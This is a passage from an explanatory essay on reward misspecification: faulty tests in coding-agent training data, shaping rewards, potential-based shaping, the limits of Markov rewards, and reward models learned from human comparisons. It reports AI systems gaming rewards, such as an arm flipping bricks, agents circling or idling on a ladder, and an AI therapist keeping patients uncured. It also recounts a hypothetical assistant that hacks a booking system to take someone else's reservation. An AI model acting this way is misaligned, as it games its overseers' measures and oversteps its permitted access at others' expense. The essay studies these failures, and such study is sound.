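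These two audits covered benchmarks, where a faulty test gives a model the wrong score, but the same kind of fault in training gives it the wrong reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like those benchmarks. Two language models examined each check in the tests, and wherever either suspected a fault, they wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue. The researchers counted an error only if the tests actually rejected such a fix.

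The researchers judged 2,001 tasks and found that 55 percent had a test that rejects correct fixes. They used language models to decide whether an alternative fix was reasonable, which leaves room for error, but two of the researchers reviewed a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. For 33 of 45 suspect checks, both agreed that neither the issue nor the existing code specified what the test required.

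The errors were most common in tasks where the model seemed weakest. In a sample of the original tasks, Zhang and colleagues found such a test in 74 percent of those that a small language model failed in all eight attempts, but in only 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to one task's description raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight. A developer who saw only the eight failures would probably have thought the task was too hard for the model.

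Developers often discard tasks that a model never solves. This removes many faulty tests, but few of those that affect training. If all eight attempts earn 0, each reward equals the group's average, and the model learns nothing from the task under GRPO. The harmful tasks are those that some attempts pass for the wrong reason. One issue called for a warning about an outdated kind of input but didn't specify the wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the original programmers' sentence, while four others failed only because their wording differed, so the reward trained the model to guess the wording.

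Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better rewards produce better models. They trained the same model three times on 512 original tasks and three times on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on one benchmark and 2.7 points higher on another, where training on the original tasks had produced no improvement. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved, without checking any tests, did not produce this gain. The experiment covers only one small model, and scores varied between runs by about as much as the gains, but it suggests that faulty rewards waste much of the training.

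The audit also found that the tests accepted many faulty fixes. About 26 percent of the distinct fixes that passed the tests broke something that the original programmers' fix had left working. The share stayed between 19 and 36 percent whether the model passed a task rarely or often.

Random errors would not produce that pattern. If every task's tests accepted 5 percent of incorrect fixes, incorrect fixes would make up about 37 percent of passes on a task the model passes one time in eight, but less than 1 percent on a task it passes seven times in eight. The actual shares suggest that some tests repeatedly accept the same mistakes, a case that Rad and colleagues' reassuring result does not cover. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of the incorrect fixes, and the model's benchmark scores did not change detectably. But those benchmarks also accept some incorrect fixes,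 so they could not show whether the model was making fewer of them.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found a lower rate in data that developers had used to train an open coding model. Language models judged 6.9 percent of 873 fixes wrong, although all of them had passed their tests. In a second collection the figure was 5.4 percent. The data and the definition of a wrong fix differ from Zhang and colleagues', and no person checked Rajan's labels, so the true rate is uncertain. These rates also don't measure how often models exploit such tests, whether deliberately or accidentally.

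### Rewards too rare to learn from

An agent can't learn from a reward it never earns, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a model that starts with no chance of producing a correct answer never gains one, because training can only increase the frequency of things the model already does occasionally. Engineers call a reward *sparse* if it is zero almost everywhere.

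Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, faced this problem with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm and its fingers had nine joints, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Success was easy to define because the bricks' positions were always available in the simulator. The reward was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise.

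With this reward, the arm could learn to lift a brick when that was the whole task, or to stack a brick it already held. It never learned to do both in sequence, because random movements almost never produced a stack. Popov and colleagues therefore added shaping rewards for the earlier stages.

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
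| Bricks stacked | 1 |

Rewarding the arm only for lifting and stacking taught it to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reward for getting close sped this up, but the arm still learned only to grasp. It learned the whole task only after the researchers added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the brick approached its place. The finished policies stacked the bricks from 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starting positions.

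The shaping rewards caused failures of their own. In one version, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick, because letting go would end the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. Suppose 100 steps remain. Holding the brick earns 0.25 a step, or 25 in total. Suppose also that a successful stack would earn 1 a step for the last 80 steps and a failed attempt would earn nothing. If the arm succeeds one time in ten, an attempt earns 8 on average. Holding on earns more until the arm succeeds nearly one time in three, and the arm cannot get better at stacking without trying it.

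The flipped brick described earlier also came from a shaping reward. Popov and colleagues assumed that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. But they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, so flipping it was enough to earn the reward. Krakovna and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to describe a finished stack, noting that a fuller description would require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to be aligned with the blue brick's top. In Popov and colleagues' account, however, the reward for the finished stack was correct, and the loophole was in the shaping reward they added to make the task learnable.

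This kind of misspecification is particularly hard to blame on carelessness about goals. The researchers knew what they wanted and could measure it perfectly in the simulator, but training on that measurement alone failed. On a real robot, they would also have needed extra equipment to locate the bricks and compute most of these rewards.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot change which policies are best. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each situation s that typically expresses how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives, in addition to its ordinary reward,

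γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a situation with higher potential and pays when it moves back.

In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) explains the theorem with a bicycle that can move forwards or backwards along a short row of positions leading to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer might add 3 points for every move towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point and leaves the bicycle where it started. It can repeat this for ever, and because rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), it always gains by delaying the goal for another round.

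Now suppose the designer gives successive places the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The +3 and −3 cancel, so the bicycle loses 2 points on a round trip, as it did before the shaping.

The discount factor has to appear in the formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because a later penalty counts for less than an earlier bonus. If γ is 0.9 and the designer adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, moving from potential 0 to 3 and back earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, so every round trip gives a small net gain. With the correct formula, the step forward earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 and the step back earns 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. Discounting turns the −3 into −2.7, and the total is zero.

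The same cancellation happens along any path. Over a run that passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term. Only the potential of the starting situation remains, and the agent's choices cannot affect it. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so their order stays the same. If runs end, the designer must set the potential of the final situation to zero. Otherwise the agent can increase its total reward by stopping in a situation with a high potential.

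Randløv and Alstrøm had encountered the bicycle problem in a more realistic simulation in 1998. As Klassen recounts, they rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The boat in CoastRunners also circled for intermediate rewards. If its shaping reward had been the change in a potential that depended on its position, each lap would have returned it to the same potential and earned it no net shaping reward.

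Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. The Lego arm's rewards did not have the safe form, because the arm received them at every step that the brick stayed in the air. With a potential, the arm would have received a bonus once for raising the brick and lost it when it put the brick down. Measuring from the wrong point would still have given the arm a bad hint, but flipping the brick could not have become a better policy than stacking it.

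The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but training may not reach that policy. A robot arm with a misleading potential might still spend all its training time flipping bricks. The ideal potential is the highest value the agent can achieve from each situation, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so she has to estimate them, for example from the distance to the goal. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding such a reward has the same effect as starting the agent with the potentials as its first estimates of value. The agent can correct those estimates through experience, but an ordinary bonus remains part of the reward permanently.

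The theorem also holds when the original reward is flawed. If a coding task's tests reject correct fixes, the optimal policy with potential-based shaping is still the one that satisfies the faulty tests.

Engineers can sometimes avoid shaping by changing where the agent starts. Popov and colleagues began each Lego run at a random point along a path that an already trained controller had taken, so the bricks were sometimes almost stacked when the new agent took over. Rewarding only the finished stack was then enough. Every agent learned the task within a million steps, which 16 robots could complete in less than an hour. With the same reward, starting some runs with the brick already in the gripper had not been enough. The method needs a person or program that can already do at least part of the task.

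## What a single number cannot express

Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward, which is one number per step that the training procedure adds up. Engineers would face this limit even if they knew exactly what people want and could measure all of it.

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (records of what the agent observes and does) and between gambles on histories. They prove that a matching reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

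| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B |
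| Temporal indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step |

Completeness alone rules out some views of ethics. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject the idea that some values cannot be compared.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that the designer can give each history a number so that better gambles have higher averages. Temporal indifference then lets the designer split that number into rewards that each depend only on the latest step, which researchers call *Markov* rewards. A goal that breaks only this last condition still has a matching reward, but that reward must depend on earlier steps. If a goal breaks any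 of the other four, no reward of either kind matches it.

### A goal that needs memory

A hypothetical hospital robot moves back and forth between two corridors whatever it does, and in each it can keep left or right. The staff do not mind which side it keeps to, provided it is the same in both.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward expresses the mirror image of this task, in which the agent must act differently in the two places. The same proof works here. Let a_L and a_R be the total discounted reward that the robot collects in the first corridor over a whole run by keeping left or right, and let b_L and b_R be the totals for the second. The robot's four policies are worth:

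- always left: a_L + b_L
- always right: a_R + b_R
- left, then right: a_L + b_R
- right, then left: a_R + b_L

The values of the two consistent policies have the same sum as the values of the two mixed ones. If both consistent policies have the highest possible value, M, the values of the mixed policies must add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and all four policies are optimal. The equal sums also mean that no reward can rank both consistent policies above both mixed ones, even by unequal amounts.

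The task breaks temporal indifference, which allows a shared first step to shrink the difference between two histories but not to reverse their order. Here the first step reverses their order, because the better side to keep to in the second corridor is the side the agent kept to in the first.

The designer can solve the problem by including the side the robot last used in its description of the situation, and giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot keeps to that side. Engineers call this enlarging the state. Here the state grows only a little, because one remembered action is enough. But a reward that could depend on every choice of side over 20 steps would have to distinguish 2²⁰ sequences, more than a million.

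The designer could also reward one good policy instead of trying to express the whole goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is optimal under some Markov reward. One such reward is 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. For the robot, this could mean rewarding left in both corridors, which has no downside for the staff.

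In harder tasks, a designer who already knows the right action in every situation has little need for reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate add that the order of the other policies also matters, because training often stops before reaching the best one. For example, the reward for keeping left ranks "always right" last, below policies that mix left and right, even though the staff like "always right" as much as "always left".

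Such goals also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may be a poor guide to what people want, though, since human goals usually have more structure.

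Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment, and a reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. In a known building, a designer can list the places with no way back and penalize entering them. No single reward works for every building, because the same doorway may lead somewhere with no way back in one building but not in another.

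### Several aims at once

Designers often want several things, such as a taxi that is safe, punctual and economical. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies by their totals on several measures only if the ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of those totals. A designer therefore cannot use such a reward to give one aim absolute priority over another, to rank policies by how many targets they meet, or to rank them by their lowest total on any measure.

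For example, suppose a robot delivers hot meals to two wards. It can bring ten to the first ward and none to the second, do the reverse, or split its time and bring four to each. Splitting is best if we judge each policy by the ward that gets fewer meals. If we instead add up the meals with positive weights w₁ and w₂, splitting scores 4w₁ + 4w₂, and the other two policies score 10w₁ and 10w₂. The better of those two scores at least their average, 5w₁ + 5w₂, so no positive weights make splitting the best policy.

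If the hospital cares about each ward's *average* number of meals, the two one-ward policies are equally bad, but tossing a coin each day to decide which ward to serve is better than either, because each ward then averages five. This preference violates independence. No reward can express this preference, because the coin toss's expected reward is the average of the two policies' expected rewards, so it can't exceed both.

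Memory does not change that, but it allows a slightly different goal. The robot can count the meals it delivers to each ward and receive the smaller count as its reward at the end of the day. Tossing the coin then scores zero every day and splitting the meals scores four, which may be closer to what the hospital wanted.

Expressing caution about risk also requires memory of past rewards. Skalse and Abate compare a certain reward of 5 with a 50 percent chance of 11. A designer might value the first five points of a run at 1 each and any further points at 0.5. An agent with no points should take the certain 5, because the gamble is worth only 0.5 × (5 + 3) = 4. An agent that already has five points should gamble, because the certain reward is now worth 2.5 and the gamble 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75. A Markov reward cannot represent this difference unless the state includes the running total.

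Engineers can also add constraints, such as a limit on a robot's average accident rate. If the limit is one accident per thousand hours, a slow policy with five deliveries an hour and no accidents is better than a fast one with ten deliveries an hour and two accidents per thousand hours. But mixing each policy half and half with staying parked reverses the order, because the fast mixture meets the limit and makes five deliveries an hour, while the slow one makes 2.5. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that constraints can break independence.

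Whether this is a problem with rewards or with the constraint is debatable. A designer who minds every accident equally could set a fixed penalty for each and would have no reason to reverse her preference. But a limit is often easier to choose than a penalty. Skalse and Abate also point out that algorithms already exist for constraints, strict priorities and risk aversion, so their theorems about what a single reward can express do not limit what reinforcement learning can train a system to do.

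Having many aims is a separate difficulty. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that realistic choices involve so many interacting values that nobody can specify a complete measure of them. Even 24 criteria for choosing a product would need 24 weights, plus 276 more numbers if every pair interacts. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write the measure by hand, but it does not show that a single number is too limited, because the reward within a single step can be any function of what happens, including a large neural network.

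### Aims with different horizons

Aims can also conflict because they discount the future differently. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, while a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

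| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan of the four.

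Pitis proves that, under mild conditions on how aims are combined, no Markov reward can reliably combine aims with different discount factors. His remedy is to multiply each aim's weight by its own discount factor after every step, which requires the agent to remember only one extra number per aim. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Starting work is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent works.

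### People who disagree

A reward for a system that serves many people has to combine their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a weighted sum is the only way to do this if each person's preferences and the group's meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, everyone uses the same probabilities, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is. The theorem supports using a single number, but it does not determine how much weight each person should get.

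Developers of language models commonly ask annotators to compare pairs of answers and train a reward on their choices. If 60 out of 100 annotators prefer a blunt answer to a medical question and 40 prefer a gentle one, a majority vote labels the blunt answer as better, while averaging gives it 0.6 and the gentle answer 0.4. Either way, the policy with the highest reward gives the blunt answer every time, as it would if the split were 99 to 1.

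If 60 percent of people approve of the blunt answer and 40 percent approve of the gentle one, always giving the blunt answer earns an average approval of 0.6. Giving the blunt answer 60 percent of the time and the gentle one 40 percent earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so a reward for approval ranks this mix lower, even though it might seem fairer.

Averaging and voting can pick different answers when one option is a compromise. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rate a blunt answer 1 and a gentle one 0, the other 40 do the reverse, and all 100 rate a frank but kind answer 0.8. The compromise has a higher average rating than the blunt answer, 0.8 to 0.6, but loses a vote against it by 60 to 40. A vote does not record how strongly people feel, and ratings do so only if people use the scale in the same way.

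How much the minority loses also depends on whether the same people are in it each time. Over ten such questions, annotators whose views are unrelated from one question to the next will get their way about six times on average, but the same 40 people could be outvoted all ten times. A developer can avoid some of these losses by adding each user's preferences to the state, so that the model can be blunt with some people and gentle with others. This does not help with a shared decision, such as whether to remove a video from a public website.

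With three or more options, majority voting may not produce a ranking. If one annotator ranks three answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce that cycle.

In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. If such a rule always respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options using only how individuals rank those two, it copies one person's ranking, whatever everyone else wants.

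Arrow's theorem does not show that every group has inconsistent preferences, or that no reward can serve many people. It does not apply to the 60/40 split, because a vote between two options always gives a consistent result. It also assumes that the rule for combining preferences uses only each person's ranking of the options. The theorem does not cover Harsanyi's weighted sum, which also uses the strength of people's preferences, but someone then has to decide how to compare that strength between people.

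### Values that conflict and change

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that any fixed formula can represent human values well enough to keep an increasingly capable and autonomous AI system aligned. He combines three problems:

- Records of what people choose do not establish what a system ought to do. An annotator may pick an answer out of deep conviction, on a whim or by misunderstanding it, and the record looks the same.
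- Some values may have no common measure. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that a content moderator who has to weigh free expression against users' safety has no correct weights to discover.
- AI systems change the world that people had in mind when they specified the values. Developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains itself clearly. If it later becomes able to give clear explanations that do not match its internal processing, "transparent" could mean two different things.

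Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. Collecting more data helps only if people's choices reflect consistent values. Keeping several objectives separate means that someone has to choose them, because the data do not determine them. Either solution goes out of date as the system changes its surroundings. He attributes the problem to what he calls closure, which occurs when a specification stops responding to the process it governs. By his definition, a system is closed if both its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret values are fixed, even if its other parameters keep changing.

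Much of this argument also applies to systems without fixed rewards. Spizzirri acknowledges that fresh data about people's choices are still only data about choices, and that an open system would have to choose between conflicting values whenever it acts, as people do. A fixed reward adds a narrower problem because it keeps applying the same rule for weighing values until someone changes it, although that rule can give different weights in different situations.

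The argument from changing concepts applies more directly to fixed rewards. Spizzirri says that retraining on new preferences does not solve the problem, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. This seems too strong, since people can also change their vocabulary. Once developers notice that a clear explanation can be false, they can ask for separate judgments of clarity and accuracy. The old reward may do damage before they notice, and accuracy may be hard to judge, but revision can still help.

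A formal rule can also allow for changing preferences. Pitis considers an agent whose preference changes over ten days from constant play to occasional play. His rule gradually reduces the influence of earlier preferences, at a rate the designer chooses. If earlier preferences never fade, the agent plays once and then works forever, which scores 3.20 by its first-day preferences. With a retention factor of 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which scores 3.105 by the same preferences. The example assumes that the designer knows how the preferences will change, and choosing the rate requires a judgment about how much past preferences should constrain later choices.

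Spizzirri considers closed specifications often adequate for limited, supervised tools, and he does not claim to have proved that every closed method must fail. As evidence that the danger is real, he cites experiments in which language models with tools and more autonomy misbehaved more than ordinary evaluations would suggest. Goal misgeneralization could also explain those results, so they do not establish closure as the cause.

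His alternative is a system that keeps revising its values through interaction with people. He acknowledges that nobody has shown how to build one and that its values might drift or be manipulated. In one of his examples, an assistant must get users' consent before taking important actions, and it learns to cultivate their trust so that they agree to things they would once have refused. Updating the reward to match what users now approve of would make this worse, because the assistant's influence on them would count as evidence of what they want.

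## Rewards learned from human choices

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not describe in code. For example, someone who cannot define tact can still pick the more tactful of two answers. Engineers therefore collect people's choices and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would judge an output, which replaces a hand-written reward. They no longer have to list every contingency, but they must assume how choices relate to what people want, and mistakes in that assumption carry over into the reward.

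### From comparisons to a policy

The usual procedure for language models, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, has three steps. First, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Second, developers fit a reward model r to these choices, usually with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

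Suppose the reward model currently gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4. The formula then predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the annotator's choice, so it is 0.37 if she chose A and 1.17 if she chose B. Training adjusts the two rewards to reduce this penalty. If 90 percent of annotators choose A, the gap between the rewards settles at about 2.2, because 1/(1 + exp(−2.2)) = 0.9. The prediction depends only on the gap, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit as well as 1.2 and 0.4.

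Third, developers train the policy π to maximize

average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this step. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's behaviour away from π₀, and λ sets its price. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A small λ therefore concentrates the policy on the answers with the highest learned reward.

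Gans gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The learned reward is 0.6 times the answer's true acceptability plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature that the annotators' choices happened to favour.

| Answer | Original probability | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

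The reward model would do well in a test on the original model's answers. Its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability, and it correctly ranks 92 percent of randomly drawn pairs of different answers. But it gives its highest score to the worst answer, which the original model rarely produces.

Before training, average acceptability is 0.743. With λ = 0.1, it rises to 0.82, mainly because answer 1 replaces answer 2. With λ = 0.005, the policy gives answer 3 about 69 percent of the time, and average acceptability drops to 0.55. As λ approaches zero, it falls to 0.4. Gans chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

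### Values and mistakes

Choices reflect people's mistakes as well as their values. A driver who takes a slow road may like the scenery or may not know about the fast road. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and ignorance. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Even someone who knew what a person would do in every situation could therefore not rule out any reward function on that evidence alone.

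Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that several absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- Each action the person takes is its own reward, and she always takes the most rewarding action available.
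- Each action she takes is the worst one available, and she always chooses the worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that for every sensible explanation, there is another of about the same complexity in which the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it. These results assume a programming language in which such reversals are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, partly because a full account of someone's biases needs many arbitrary details. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

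In the Bradley–Terry formula, the mirror image replaces r with −r for every answer and assumes that people tend to choose the answer they like *less*. The predicted probabilities stay exactly the same, so more comparisons would not help to tell the two versions apart. Developers exclude the mirror image by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because nobody can derive them from observation. They do not conclude that learning rewards is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, so they must share some normative assumptions that developers could build in.

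Any such assumption will be slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small error in it distorts the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one about programs that infer a reward from demonstrations by assuming a model of how people act. The discouraging result is that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, a tiny error in the model can produce a huge error in the reward. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, since the person deviates from the model precisely at the actions that appear in the data.

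The encouraging result puts a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between actual and assumed behaviour.

It holds if both kinds of behaviour respond to the reward in a regular way (technically, if both are strongly log-concave with constant c). For instance, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task that violates this condition, but the biases they simulated, such as short-sightedness, caused no sudden jumps in the error.

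They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The error shrank as the researchers made the assumed player more like the real ones, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model of the player caused a large error in the inferred reward. However, the program had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, while a language model's reward model has to judge answers on every subject.

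### What else the person could have chosen

A choice reveals preferences only in relation to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) imagines a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both bags will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

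Suppose the robot initially gives equal probability to two theories. In the first, the flashy bag is worth 2 to her and the plain bag 0. In the second, the values are reversed. The Bradley–Terry formula gives her purchase of the flashy bag a probability of 0.88 under the first theory and 0.12 under the second, so the robot becomes 88 percent confident that she likes flashy bags. But if she saw only the flashy bag, she would have bought it under either theory, and the robot should have stayed at 50 percent.

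Some of these errors cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would make the same choice from the real and the assumed set of options, and errors in either direction are equally likely, the expected loss is zero. The worst cases occurred when the best option was missing from the person's real options but present in the assumed ones. In one test, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square labelled "goal". The best route avoided lava but never reached that square, so the person demonstrated a route through lava. The robot inferred that she had considered the safe route and rejected it.

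Comparisons between two answers reduce this problem, because the annotator can see both. But she may not know how the system produced them. In a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs up for getting a table, but the reward model learns that hacking was good.

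### Means taken for ends

A person who makes no mistakes and sees everything can still provide misleading data, because people choose many things for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) opens with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might enjoy vegetables, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice would be the same. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

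Their main example shows how much damage this confusion can do. An agent moves between three states and should maximize its average reward per step. The *common state* earns 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes the agent to the *instrumental goal*, which earns −1 per step and where it can stay for any number of steps. When it leaves, it moves to the *terminal goal*, which earns a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

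When M = 100 and ε = 1/98, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 98 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 99 in 100 steps, or 0.99 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The *value* of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there on, compared with the long-run average. The instrumental goal has a high value because an agent that reaches it has finished the slow part of the journey. The table sets the common state's value at 0 and shows what happens if a learned reward is 97 percent true reward and 3 percent value.

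| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.0 | 1.94 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

The agent earns (1.94 + 99.97)/100 = 1.02 per step under the learned reward if it moves on, and 1.94 per step if it stays at the instrumental goal. It therefore stays, which is the worst policy under the true reward. With these numbers, a mixture with just over 2 percent value would be enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

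Ordinary reward learning can produce a mixture of reward and value. Developers may ask people to compare short clips of behaviour and then fit the Bradley–Terry formula to the total reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by that total plus the value of the state in which it ends. With single-step clips, unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a blend of reward and value. The people in this model judge value perfectly, so the error comes entirely from fitting their choices as if they ignored what happens after the clip.

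The same values would be harmless as potentials in the shaping method of Ng, Harada and Russell, because an agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would receive the bonus for reaching it only once. With a learned reward, the agent receives that bonus again at every step it stays there.

The proofs cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect problems when an agent can reach the truly rewarding states only rarely but can stay in states that are promising but unrewarding. Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and finishing the level ended the game. The agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there.

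Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from transcripts of such sessions would probably favour each short success. The AI therapist could then keep producing one-minute successes without curing the patient, since a cured patient would stop coming. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then get stuck at some other intermediate goal. A chatbot trained only on single answers has less opportunity to get stuck at an intermediate goal, because each run ends with the answer.

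### AI judges and written rubrics

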